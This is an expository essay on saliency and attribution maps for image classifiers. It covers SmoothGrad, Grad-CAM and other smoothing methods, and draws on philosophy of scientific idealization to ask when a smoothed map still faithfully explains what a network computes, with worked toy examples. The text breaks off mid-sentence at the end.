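# When smoothing an explanation of a neural network hides what the network computes

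## Why explanation maps look noisy and how they are cleaned

An attribution map scores each part of an input by how much it influenced a neural network's output. For a network that labels photographs, the map is usually a heat map laid over the photograph, bright where a pixel mattered and dark where it did not. People use these maps to check whether a network that labelled a photograph "dog" relied on the dog or on the lawn behind it. Many of the maps are grainy, with bright dots scattered over both object and background, so researchers smooth them by averaging, blurring, filtering or simplifying until a recognisable shape emerges. Smoothing makes a map easier to read, but it sometimes removes a detail that the network used, and the map looks just as convincing without it.

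### Class scores and gradients

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, three for each pixel of a colour image, and computes a class score for each category it can assign. The category with the highest score is its answer. Most classifiers then convert the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax. Explanation methods usually start from the score before that conversion, since the probability of "dog" can rise just because the score for "cat" has dropped.

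Which pixels does a class score depend on? For a very simple classifier the answer is easy to read off. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, the weight on each pixel gives its importance. A deep network computes something far more tangled, but close to any one image it behaves almost like a weighted sum, in the way that a short stretch of a curve is almost straight. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, built their maps on this approximation. Near a given image x₀, they wrote the score as

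S(x) ≈ w · x + b,

where w is the derivative of the score with respect to the image, taken at x₀. This list of derivatives is the gradient. Each entry is the rate at which the score changes when one pixel value rises slightly and all the others stay put. A single backward pass through the network yields the whole list, and the gradient drawn as a picture, with no cleaning, is the raw gradient map. Other authors call it a saliency map, a sensitivity map or a "vanilla" gradient.

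Researchers usually process even this map a little. Simonyan and colleagues discarded the sign of each derivative and kept only the largest of the three colour values at each pixel, so a bright dot in their pictures marks a pixel where a small change would raise or lower the score a lot.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey of attribution methods, points out that a feature can matter a great deal and still have a gradient near zero if the score has levelled off around the image being explained. A dark pixel in a raw gradient map therefore shows that a tiny change to that pixel would barely affect the score, though removing it might have a much larger effect.

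### The speckle and the question it raises

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) show a typical raw gradient map for a photograph of a gazelle. The map is noisy, and they judged that it matches the regions a person would pick out only roughly at best. They considered several explanations. The map may be accurate, and pixels that seem randomly scattered may be central to the network's decision. The gradient may be a poor measure of importance. Or the derivatives may fluctuate sharply and meaninglessly between images that look identical, which was the conjecture behind their smoothing method. They wrote that "a priori we cannot determine if this noise reflects an underlying truth", and asked for further evidence for or against their conjecture.

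Deleting the dots loses no information about the network if they are a by-product of how the map is calculated, but if the network uses those pixels, a map without them is wrong, even if it looks better.

The question was still open eight years later. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) try to trace a network's answer on a test image back to particular regions of particular training images. They first measure how similar a training image and a test image are in the changes each would make to the network's parameters. Then they differentiate that similarity with respect to the training image's pixels, which gives a new kind of gradient map that is also speckled. They write that it "remains uncertain whether this noise encodes real features of the learned model" or comes from the limits of the method. They smooth the maps anyway, typically by averaging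 over 50 noisy copies of each image. A few lines later, they describe the fluctuations as often not meaningful and cite the SmoothGrad paper, where the idea was offered as a conjecture.

Their check on the finished maps doesn't resolve the matter either. They kept only the 10% of training-image pixels that the smoothed map ranked highest, then took one further training step on those pixels. The error measure on the test image fell by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 when they kept random pixels. This suggests that the smoothed maps do find pixels that matter, but a comparison with random pixels doesn't show whether the discarded speckle also contained useful information.

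Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, treat the speckle as an artefact of how networks shrink images between layers, while Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that it reflects a real reliance on fine detail. A later method, presented in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (November 2026), is still meant to suppress the noise while preserving the model's genuine sensitivity, which assumes that the two can be told apart.

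A person can't tell whether a map is faithful by looking at it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) observe in *AttributionLab* that a map can seem unreasonable to a person and still be faithful, and that a sensible-looking map can miss what the network uses. They avoided this problem by setting the weights of a small network by hand, so they knew in advance which pixels affected its output and could score each kind of map against them. Nobody has that knowledge for a network that learned its weights from data.

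### Grad-CAM, a map that starts out smooth

Some explanation maps never show speckle because they come from a different part of the network. A convolutional network, long the standard type for images, processes a picture in layers. Each layer produces a stack of activation maps, and each map shows how strongly one detector responded at each position. Later layers have fewer positions, and their detectors respond to larger things, such as parts of objects.

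Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the activation maps of the last convolutional layer and work out how much each one supports the class in question. They compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every activation in a map, then average those gradients over all positions, which leaves one weight per map. They add up the activation maps using these weights and set every negative total to zero:

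L = ReLU(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …),

where A₁, A₂ and so on are the activation maps, α₁, α₂ and so on are the averaged gradients, and ReLU is the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. On the networks they used, the result is a grid of 14 by 14 numbers. To lay the grid over the photograph, software enlarges it and fills in the gaps by interpolation.

Grad-CAM distinguishes between classes better than pixel-level gradients do. For a photograph containing both a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found that the pixel-level maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical, while Grad-CAM highlighted the right animal in each case. But Grad-CAM's maps are less detailed. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each number in the grid covers a block of 256 pixels, and enlarging the map can't restore a stripe thinner than that block. In one of the researchers' own examples, the heat map easily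 locates the cat but leaves it unclear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. To recover details such as the stripes and pointed ears, they multiplied the heat map by a fine-grained gradient map.

*FAME* (2026), which proposes an alternative, points out that enlarging the grid also assumes each position in the activation map depends only on the pixels directly beneath it. In deep networks, each position depends on a much larger region of the image, so a patch may be bright because of pixels some distance outside it. In the hand-built network of Zhang and colleagues, Grad-CAM highlighted most of the pixels that counted in favour of a class, but resizing blurred the highlight onto pixels that did not count. Grad-CAM also sets negative totals to zero, so evidence against the class never appears.

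### Four places to smooth

Methods for cleaning explanation maps differ mainly in whether they change the input, the finished map, the network's internal representation or the network itself.

Smoothing at the input leaves the network unchanged and computes its gradient at many images instead of one. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the photograph. Integrated Gradients, another common method, averages it along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the result by the difference between the two. Mehrpanah and colleagues write many such methods as a single formula, the average gradient over a chosen set of altered inputs. The raw gradient map is the special case in which the set contains only the original image. Any other choice describes a neighbourhood or a path, and that description may not hold at the original image.

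Smoothing a map is ordinary image processing, often in several steps, and doesn't involve the network. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) keeps only positive contributions, averages them over the colour channels, applies a median filter (which replaces each value with the middle value of its surroundings), rescales the result to the range from 0 to 1, multiplies it by 7 and clips everything above 1. As a result of the last two steps, any pixel with more than a seventh of the maximum contribution appears at full strength. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) describes a cruder filter for heat maps, which sets a fixed percentage of the weakest values to zero on the grounds that they typically belong to the background. Muzellec and colleagues remove all variation finer than a chosen cut-off.

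Smilkov and colleagues noticed that a few pixels have gradients so much higher than the rest that the map may come out almost entirely black without clipping values at about the 99th percentile. Clipping makes the other pixels visible but hides how extreme those few were.

Researchers can also smooth a network's internal representation, between input and output. One way is to rewrite a layer's activations, which form a long list of numbers, as a sum of components, keep the largest few, and explain only the information those components carry. Blurring the activation maps is a spatial version of the same idea. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) insert a block after an early stage of the network that blurs each activation map, remixes the blurred maps and adds the result back to the originals, so fine variation can still reach later layers.

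Bhusal and colleagues add their blurring block before training, however, so their method also belongs with those that change the model. These methods are meant to produce a network whose raw gradient map is already clean. Smilkov and colleagues got sharper maps by adding noise to the training images. Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the ReLU operation, which has a sharp corner at zero, with a rounded version. Training with this version lowered their measure of fine variation in the raw gradient map from 0.390 to 0.202. Bhusal and colleagues combined their block with adversarial training, which trains the network on images with small changes chosen to mislead it as much as possible.

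Retraining produces a new network, and the map describes that network exactly, with no further treatment. In the experiments by Bhusal and colleagues, the new network was also less accurate. Accuracy on ordinary images from ImageNette, a small set of photographs, was 96.3% after normal training, 70.8% after adversarial training and 66.6% after adversarial training with the blurring block. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, accuracy fell by about ten points. The 65 people in their study rated the maps from the blurred, adversarially trained networks as more sufficient and more trustworthy. But those maps don't explain the original, more accurate network, which may have relied on the very details that the new one has learned to ignore.

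Published maps often combine several of these steps, and a reader can't tell from the picture which ones. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a set of recommendations for software that analyses tissue slides, asks authors to state the noise level and number of copies for SmoothGrad, and similar details for a related method. It also warns that fine detail in a map can come from the texture of a particular scanner or stain instead of from the tissue. But if the classifier itself relies on scanner texture, the grainy map is accurate, and smoothing it would hide a serious fault.

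### Two meanings of frequency

Much of this literature describes speckle as "high-frequency noise", but "frequency" has two meanings that are easily confused. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) distinguish them in *Frequency Principle*. Spatial frequency is a property of a single picture. It is high where brightness changes abruptly from one pixel to the next, as at a sharp edge, and zero in a picture of uniform grey. Function frequency, which they call response frequency, is a property of the network, and it is high if a small change to the whole input can change the output a lot.

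A classifier with four input pixels shows how much the two can differ. Its weights are +1, −1, +1, −1, and a positive score means one class while a negative score means the other. The input (1, 0, 1, 0) scores 2, and (0, 1, 0, 1) scores −2. Because the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, the raw gradient map is the list of weights for every input. The table shows the map after each treatment and the scores a classifier would produce if it used that map as its weights. The blur replaces each weight with the average of itself and the next weight, pairing the last with the first.

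| Treatment | Resulting map | Score of (1, 0, 1, 0) | Score of (0, 1, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1, −1, +1, −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Average neighbouring weights | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average gradients over noisy inputs | +1, −1, +1, −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Take absolute values | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |

Blurring the map erases all the evidence, because the alternation that looks like noise is the entire rule this classifier uses. Averaging gradients over noisy inputs does not change the map, because the gradient is the same everywhere. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* shows more generally that averaging signed gradients in this way produces the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model, and that smoothing a weighted sum with balanced noise leaves it unchanged.

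Taking absolute values preserves where the important pixels are but removes the pattern of signs. The map correctly shows that all four pixels matter, but a classifier that used those absolute values as its weights couldn't tell the two inputs apart. There are still decent reasons to take absolute values. Smilkov and colleagues found that it gave clearer pictures on ordinary photographs, possibly because the sign depends on context. A ball produces gradients of opposite sign depending on whether it is dark on a bright background or white on a dark one.

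Now take the opposite case, a classifier whose score is the sine of 100 times the sum of the four pixels. All four pixels always have the same gradient, so the map is flat and blurring doesn't change it. Yet raising every pixel by 0.008, about two brightness steps out of 255, reverses the sign of the whole map. Averaging over noisy inputs hides the score's dependence on every pixel, because with noise of any ordinary size the upward and downward slopes cancel and the average is near zero.

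A bound that Bhusal and colleagues derive for one-layer models puts the same contrast in general terms. If the score is H(w · x), for some smooth function H, then moving the input from x to x′ changes the raw gradient map by at most

(largest curvature of H) × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖,

where ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a list of numbers. For the alternating classifier the curvature is zero, so the map never changes. For the sine it reaches 10,000. The order of the weights does not enter the bound at all, which means that one could shuffle the pixels, and so make the map as speckled or as smooth as one liked, without affecting its stability.

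In real photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Under that condition, Mehrpanah and colleagues derive a link between the two frequencies. A network whose output changes more sharply should have more fine variation in its raw gradient maps. Their experiments support this on average. Fine variation in the maps rose on each dataset they tried as they moved the rounded ReLU back towards the sharp one. The four-pixel inputs don't meet the condition because their neighbouring pixels differ as much as possible, and a weighted sum has no sharp changes. So speckle in a photograph classifier's map is some evidence that the function changes sharply, but a fixed, fine-grained rule can produce the same speckle. VarGrad, a relative of SmoothGrad that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also covers, records how much each pixel's gradient varies across noisy copies of the input, rather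 than the gradient's average. It is zero at every pixel for the alternating classifier and large at all four for the sine classifier.

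## When an explanation may leave out or distort detail

Every smoothed map misdescribes the network a little, either by leaving out fine variation or by presenting an average over many altered images as an explanation of a single image. Scientists accept similar faults in some of their best explanations. Philosophers call a deliberate falsehood of this kind an idealization, and they disagree about when one is acceptable.

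### The ideal gas law

The usual example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas to the amount of gas n, where R is a constant. It explains why pressure builds up in a sealed can on a hot day. Physicists derive it by assuming that the molecules never interact, although real molecules attract and repel one another.

Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, go through a derivation that makes the role of the assumption clear. The pressure follows from a quantity Z, which is a sum over all the states the gas can be in. If the N molecules ignore one another, each can be anywhere in the volume whatever the others do, and so

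Z = Vᴺ f(T)ᴺ,

where f depends only on the temperature. The pressure is kT times the rate at which the logarithm of Z changes with volume, where k is Boltzmann's constant. That rate is N/V, so P = NkT/V. This is the ideal gas law, with Nk in place of nR.

Without the assumption, the same theory gives a longer equation called the virial expansion:

PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

The B term accounts for interactions between pairs of molecules, the C term for triplets, and so on. Doubling the volume halves the pair term and quarters the triplet term. In a thin, hot gas, V is so large that every term after the 1 is tiny, which leaves the ideal gas law, PV/NkT ≈ 1.

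Physicists can check the idealization by adding the interactions back into the calculation. Under these conditions, the result barely changes. In a dense gas it changes more, so they use a different equation.

### Three reasons to idealize

*Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models* (Rohwer and Rice, 2013) summarises three kinds of idealization that the philosopher Michael Weisberg distinguished in 2007 by scientists' reasons for using them. Galilean idealization simplifies a problem that is too hard to calculate, and scientists should remove the simplification once they can do without it. Galileo had no vacuum in which to study falling bodies, so he used the least resistant medium he could find. Minimalist idealization keeps only the factors that make a difference to the phenomenon. Scientists leave the other factors out permanently, because adding them back would make the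 explanation worse. In multiple-models idealization, scientists use several models that contradict one another because no single model does everything they need. The US National Weather Service gets its most accurate forecasts from three such models.

Researchers who smooth maps rarely state whether their smoothing is Galilean or minimalist. Galilean smoothing is a stopgap until somebody learns to read the raw gradient map. Minimalist smoothing is meant to produce a permanently better explanation, so researchers who use it should give some evidence that the speckle is irrelevant.

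Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, suggests that the multiple-models approach might suit methods for explaining opaque networks. For attribution maps, this could mean publishing the raw map next to two or three smoothed ones. But she notes that researchers would need a rule for weighing conflicting explanations, and that several explanations at once can overwhelm the people they are for. She therefore thinks the approach may be useful only to engineers auditing a model.

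Rohwer and Rice add a fourth practice, in which scientists study an imaginary system to find out whether something is possible. Their example is a game-theory model of why animals hold back in fights. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, and it isn't meant to represent any real population accurately. This practice can't excuse a misleading heat map, because a heat map is supposed to explain one particular network.

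### Strevens and Potochnik on what may be distorted

The minimalist practice is closest to the usual argument for smoothing, and its best-known defence is Michael Strevens's *Depth* (2011). Strevens separates the factors that determine whether something happens from those that affect only how it happens, and argues that only the first group, the difference-makers, belong in an explanation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes Michael Strevens's procedure for finding the causes that make a difference to an event. The explainer starts with a full set of causes from which the event follows, then removes or weakens the premises as far as possible while the event still follows. When a rock breaks a window, for example, the exact angle of impact affects the pattern of cracks but, within limits, not whether the glass breaks. An explanation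 of why the window broke should therefore leave the angle out, but an explanation of the pattern of cracks has to include it.

Strevens holds that an idealization may distort only what this procedure has already removed. Such a distortion can be useful because it draws attention to what doesn't matter. A model in which molecules never collide, for example, highlights that collisions make no difference to what is being explained, which people might not have expected. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes the corresponding check, which is to replace the false assumption with a correct one and see whether the model's predictions change much.

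Angela Potochnik is more permissive in *Idealization and Many Aims*. She points out that any event fits many causal patterns at once and that no explanation can show them all. An explanation of one pattern may therefore leave out a real difference-maker that belongs to another.

Potochnik's example comes from population biology. Chance affects how common a trait becomes. This is called genetic drift, and biologists often remove it from their models by assuming that the population is infinite. She accepts this assumption when they want to show what natural selection contributed to a trait, even if drift also affected the outcome, as long as drift did not overwhelm selection. The assumption is useless for studying drift itself, and biologists who want to represent every important influence can use it only if drift was not one of them.

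Fine detail in a photograph can play the same role as drift. Suppose a classifier relies on both the outline of a dog and the texture of its fur. By Potochnik's standard, a broad heat map that omits texture could still be a fair account of where in the picture the evidence lies. It wouldn't help someone studying texture, and an inspector who wanted to know everything behind the decision couldn't rely on it without first finding out whether texture mattered. Strevens's standard is stricter. If texture made a difference to the label, the map doesn't explain the label. Applying either standard requires facts about the classifier that the heat map doesn't show.

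### Whether the falsehood itself helps

Sullivan and Khalifa think that philosophers give idealizations too much credit. In their view, the false part of an idealization only makes a calculation easier or an important point more noticeable. With more work, the virial expansion yields the same knowledge as assuming that gas molecules don't interact, including that interactions don't matter in a thin gas. The assumption leads to a true conclusion only because it agrees with that more accurate derivation. If the interaction terms had not dropped out of the derivation, it would have been wrong to treat interactions as irrelevant.

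Sullivan and Khalifa argue that a false picture can help people notice the right thing without having value as knowledge. They are answering the objection that noticing the right thing is a large part of understanding. In their deliberately silly example, people can grasp that Einstein's IQ has no effect on gases only by picturing the molecules as a community that has banished Einstein. The picture helps them, but it would be odd to say it has any value as knowledge. Sullivan and Khalifa add that mistakes and biases can be just as noticeable as careful findings, which often makes them more harmful. The same problem arises with heat maps, because a clean bright shape over a dog catches the eye whether or not the network used the dog.

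In *Abandoning Veritism*, Potochnik defends the opposite view, that idealizations help because they are false. Scientists keep using the ideal gas law even though they have more accurate equations, and she thinks a concern for truth alone can't explain why. Extra accuracy can hide the pattern they want to see. For example, game theory shows how cooperation can benefit both sides, whether they are bacteria or governments, and adding the genetics of one species of bacteria would hide what the cases have in common. But she too wants the resulting model to be approximately true, even if its assumptions are not. So on either view, a smoothed map needs checking against something more accurate.

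Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that philosophers have set the standard for this check too high by expecting scientists to reverse an idealization completely. They use examples from physics to defend looser procedures, in which the comparison can be further from full realism. People who study neural networks are better placed than most scientists to make the check, because the network that the smoothed map simplifies is always available for comparison. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they can compute the network's output for any input, repeat an experiment perfectly and alter any internal value.

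### The charge of rationalization

Some computer scientists and ethicists reject simplified explanations of opaque models altogether. They regard them as rationalizations, meaning plausible stories put together after the decision. In 2022 the philosopher Will Fleisher reconstructed their objection as an argument with three premises:

- P1: The explanation is itself a model, and it computes a different function from the original.
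- P2: The explanation is not perfectly faithful, because it sometimes gives a different answer from the original.
- P3: An explanation with both of these faults probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.

If all three are true, explanations of this kind don't provide significant understanding.

Fleisher's main example is LIME, a method that covers up parts of an image, records how the network's answer changes and fits a weighted sum to the results. The weighted sum is a different kind of model from a deep network, and it matches the network at best for images close to the original. He therefore accepts P1 and P2. He adds that if an explanation were simple enough to follow and also matched the network everywhere, the network would be unnecessary.

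He rejects P3 because the ideal gas law has both faults. It misdescribes how molecules behave, and its predictions are slightly off, but a student who learns it still understands gases better.

Smoothed maps need this defence as much as LIME does. An averaged gradient map, for instance, describes a smoothed surrogate of the network. If P3 were true, no such map could explain much about the network itself.

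Of course, plenty of false models are just wrong. Fleisher offers three signs that a falsehood is an idealization and not a mistake.

The falsehood may simplify the explanation enough for a person to follow it. He concedes that this is weak evidence on its own, since anyone can write a simple model that is false.

An explanation may signal that a factor is irrelevant by giving it an obviously false value, as the ideal gas law does by treating the interactions between molecules as zero. Fleisher sees the same device in LIME's pictures, which grey out the parts of an image that LIME rates as unimportant.

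An explanation may also leave out some causal patterns to focus attention on one. Vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours, and biologists explain this with a model of repeated exchanges between two bats in an infinite, asexual population. These assumptions leave out real influences to highlight the long-term benefit of sharing. LIME similarly ignores large changes to the input, so a feature that would matter if it changed drastically can appear unimportant.

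Fleisher treats these signs as evidence, which further facts could overturn, and he also expects the explanation to predict well. He admits that explanation methods often disagree and that successful uses may still be rare. He claims that P3 fails as a general principle, which leaves open whether any particular explanation succeeds.

### Sullivan's elimination test

Sullivan argues that although Fleisher shows that explanation methods are meant to achieve minimalist idealization, he does not show that they do.

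She contrasts the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution that the health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computation, the model let nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This overstated the share of pollution from farms and understated the share from motorways, and the limit was later removed. Although the limit did simplify the model, the distortion mattered because people used the results in a dispute over who was responsible for the pollution.

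Blurring a signed gradient map can mislead in much the same way. The blur removes fine patterns but keeps broad ones, so if a network relies on both, the blurred map overstates the relative importance of the broad ones.

To separate success from failure, Sullivan turns Strevens's procedure into a test for explanations of opaque models:

b(X − Y) = b(X), for every Y in Iₑ.

Here b is the opaque model (the "black box"), X is the full set of features in one input, and b(X) is the model's decision on that input. The explanation is e, and Iₑ is the set of features that e treats as irrelevant. Y is any subset of Iₑ, and X − Y is the input with those features removed. Removing any combination of the features in Iₑ should leave the decision unchanged.

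The test can be tried on the classifier with four pixels and weights +1, −1, +1, −1. Blurring its gradient map gave zero everywhere, so the blurred map marks all four pixels as irrelevant. The table shows the test's results for the input (1, 0, 1, 0), where 0 is black and 1 is white. A score of zero means the classifier makes no decision.

| Pixels removed | Replacement | Resulting input | Score | Decision |
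|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | Positive class |
| 1 | Black | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | Positive class |
| 3 | Black | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | Positive class |
| 1 and 3 | Black | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | None |
| 2 and 4 | Black | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | Positive class |
| 2 and 4 | White | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | None |

The blurred map fails only when pixels 1 and 3 are blacked out together. Blacking out one pixel at a time would miss this failure, which is why the rule covers every combination. A real photograph has too many combinations to try them all, so any practical test can check only a sample.

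The last two rows also show that whether pixels 2 and 4 count as difference-makers depends on what replaces them. A tester can't remove a pixel from an image, only give it another value. Painting these two black changes nothing because they were already black, but painting them white changes the decision.

A blurred map often omits a kind of pattern rather than a set of pixels, a problem that Sullivan's rule doesn't directly address. The test for this omission should remove the pattern from the image. For example, averaging each pixel of (1, 0, 1, 0) with the next gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which scores zero, so this test shows in one step that the blurred map omitted a pattern the network uses.

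Sullivan considers two other rules. One requires the explanation and the model to give the same output for every input. Current methods don't meet this standard. In a comparison she cites, the best one matched the model's output only about 85% of the time. Even a perfect match wouldn't be enough, because a substitute model can produce the same outputs using different features.

The other alternative accepts an explanation if a chosen rule holds with a probability above a set threshold. This might be enough for an engineer looking for bugs, but the most probable reason for a decision is less useful to a person who wants to know the actual reason. Sullivan suspects that even a probability of 80% is too low to support a strong causal claim.

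The elimination test takes account of which features the explanation names, but researchers have to rerun it for each decision because an explanation can pass for one photograph and fail for the next. When Sullivan wrote, she knew of no experiment that captured her rule, although researchers have run related tests on particular models, such as filtering fine detail out of images. Bacha and George ran a weaker check. They compared the highlighted pixels with random pixels, whereas an elimination test would compare the highlighted pixels with the whole image.

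### The argument for smoothing, premise by premise

With these distinctions, one can write out the case for a smoothed map in full:

1. The raw gradient map fluctuates.
2. The fluctuation makes no difference to the network's output.
3. Leaving out what makes no difference aids understanding.
4. Therefore the smoothed map explains the output better than the raw map does.

It is easy to confirm that raw maps fluctuate, and there is little dispute that leaving out irrelevant detail helps. Strevens builds his theory on this idea, and Potochnik would let an explanation leave out even more. Sullivan and Khalifa agree that it helps, but only as a convenience.

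However, the conclusion holds only if smoothing removes nothing except the fluctuation. A blur can remove harmless speckle but also spread an important pixel's score over its neighbours. Zhang and colleagues saw Grad-CAM do this in their hand-built network. Strevens permits distortion only of irrelevant factors, and spreading the score distorts a relevant one.

Whether an explanation can leave out the fluctuation depends mostly on whether the fluctuation affects the output. Only experiments on the particular network can support the claim that it doesn't, and that claim can hold for some questions but not others.

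Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 9.0 for "dog" and 4.0 for the runner-up, and removing all the fine detail lowers the "dog" score to 8.5 but leaves the label unchanged. An explanation of why the network answered "dog" can leave out the fine detail, but an explanation of why the score was 9.0 would have to include it.

If someone wants to know how easily small changes to the input can reverse a classifier's decision, the explanation should keep the fluctuation that averaging removes. The sine classifier's averaged map is close to zero everywhere, yet brightening every pixel by about two steps out of 255 almost always reverses the classifier's decision.

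We also can't infer how a network will behave on new data from a single decision. For example, a network might label a photograph "dog" if it detects either a dog's outline or a dog's fur. In a photograph with both, removing the fur texture doesn't change the label, so a map that shows only the outline passes the elimination test. A map that shows only the fur also passes, because removing the outline doesn't change the label either. Each map is adequate for this decision, but someone who saw only the outline map would be surprised when the network labels the next photograph "dog" based on the fur, even though a fence hides most of the dog.

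People sometimes expect a map to explain the world as well as the network. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this is a mistake even when the model's predictions are accurate and the explanation is faithful. The predictions show that the model tracks outcomes, and the explanation shows what the model relies on, but neither shows that the model's computation matches how the phenomenon works. For example, even a perfect map for a classifier that detects disease in tissue slides would not establish that the highlighted structure helps cause the disease.

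Someone who keeps smoothing a map until the highlight fits the dog in the image is adjusting the map to match what they know about dogs, and the network may have been using something else.

### What a blank area means

Fleisher's idea of flagging works well for the gas law because the falsehood is obvious. No physicist would take "molecules never interact" literally, so the assumption can only mean that the interactions are negligible. Sullivan similarly argues that the law succeeds mainly because its users know enough physics to see where the idealizations are. But many people who read explanations of neural networks know little about how the networks work.

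A blank area in a heat map may mean that this part of the picture had no influence, or that processing removed the evidence of it. Suppose one pixel has a gradient of zero in every noisy copy of an image, while another has +5 in half of the copies and −5 in the other half. Both average zero, so both appear blank. Blanks also appear when a filter deletes weak values or when Grad-CAM replaces negative totals with zero. Smoothed maps simplify and may focus attention usefully, but the reader can't tell from the map alone which blank areas had no influence.

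Better labelling would help. In *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, Oh (2024) defends simplified explanations provided that users know where they depart from the truth and test them against evidence, but concedes that the paper does not turn this condition into measurable criteria. For averaged gradients, it is already possible to print a VarGrad map, which shows the variation instead of the average, next to the averaged map. The VarGrad map would be dark at the pixel whose gradient is always zero and bright at the one whose gradient swings between +5 and −5, so readers could see which blank pixels in the average to distrust. It wouldn't show whether the variation affects the decision, which still requires an elimination test.

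### Matching outputs and matching steps

All the tests so far compare outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term behavioural faithfulness only for this kind of match, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs. They contrast it with explanatory faithfulness, which also requires the intermediate steps to match. By their definition, an explanation is explanatorily faithful over a given range of data to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer closely match the model's actual activations.

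The four-pixel classifier also illustrates the difference. One version adds pixels 1 and 3, adds pixels 2 and 4, and subtracts the second total from the first. Another subtracts pixel 2 from pixel 1, subtracts pixel 4 from pixel 3, and adds the results. For the input (1, 0, 1, 0), the intermediate values are 2 and 0 in the first version and 1 and 1 in the second, but the final score is 2 in both. The two versions give the same score for every possible input, so they also have the same gradients and the same results in every elimination test on their pixels. An explanation of one version would therefore be faithful to the other's behaviour but wrong about how it works, because the first compares two totals and the second adds up contrasts between neighbouring pixels.

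How much omitted or distorted detail matters depends on the kind of explanation. An attribution map scores parts of the input without describing the steps between input and output, so it is fair to judge it by whether those parts affect the output. Researchers who simplify a network's internal activations and present the result as what the network represents are making a claim about those steps. Matching outputs can't settle that claim, so they have to compare the simplified activations with the original ones or intervene on the activations inside the network.

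## Averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image

SmoothGrad averages the raw gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image. Gradients that change sign from copy to copy cancel out, leaving those that stay the same. Whether the cancelled gradients matter depends on how large a change to the image we are considering. For simple functions, we can calculate the answer exactly.

### The procedure and its settings

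The method has four steps:

1. Choose a noise level s, usually 10 to 20% of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values.
2. Add a separate random number to every colour value in the photograph, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s.
3. Compute the raw gradient map of the class score for this noisy copy.
4. Repeat with fresh noise until there are about 50 maps, and average them.

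As a formula, the smoothed map is

M̂(x) = (1/n) × [M(x + ε₁) + M(x + ε₂) + … + M(x + εₙ)],

where M(x) is the raw gradient map at image x, n is the number of copies and each ε is one pattern of noise. In an ordinary image with 256 brightness levels, 10% noise typically moves each colour value by about 25 steps, so the copies are visibly grainy.

Smilkov and colleagues chose the noise level and the number of copies by eye. Noise of 10 to 20% seemed to give a sharp map that still kept the structure of the photograph, though the best level varied from image to image. They saw little further change beyond 50 copies.

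A map that looks stable may still contain random error. *AdaptGrad* (2024) describes SmoothGrad as a Monte Carlo method, one that uses a random sample to estimate an average over all possible noise patterns. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of copies, so averaging 50 copies leaves about 14% of the random variation found in a single copy, and averaging 800 leaves about 3.5%.

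### The evidence for averaging

Smilkov and colleagues based the method on a plot of one pixel's gradient. They gradually changed a photograph into a noisy copy of itself, made by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A person couldn't tell the first image from the last, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. Yet the derivatives for the pixel's red, green and blue values changed sharply, even relative to the largest derivative in the image. They concluded that the gradient at any one image is less meaningful than an average of the gradients at nearby images.

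The plot shows that a pixel's gradient can depend on differences too small to see. It doesn't show that the fluctuation is meaningless, because the score for a label can change while the label stays the same. The plot also covers much smaller changes than the method averages over. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of 0.01 is a tenth of the lowest level that Smilkov and colleagues recommend.

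They also judged the finished maps by eye, since nobody knew what the correct maps were. In a random sample of 200 images, they found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than raw gradient maps or Integrated Gradients, especially when the object stood against a plain background. By "coherent" they meant that the highlights fell on the object rather than its surroundings. But if a network relied on the lawn behind a dog, a faithful map would highlight the lawn and fail this criterion.

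The other criterion, whether the maps distinguish objects of different classes, is harder to satisfy by accident. For a photograph containing two objects, the SmoothGrad paper made a map for each class and subtracted one from the other. A method that outlined every object regardless of class would leave nothing after the subtraction. SmoothGrad separated the two objects better than the alternatives, judged again by eye. The paper left open whether the maps get sharper for some other reason, such as noise disturbing some textures more than others.

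### The function that the average describes

To see why the smoothed map is the exact gradient of a smoothed model, fix the n patterns of noise and define a new score,

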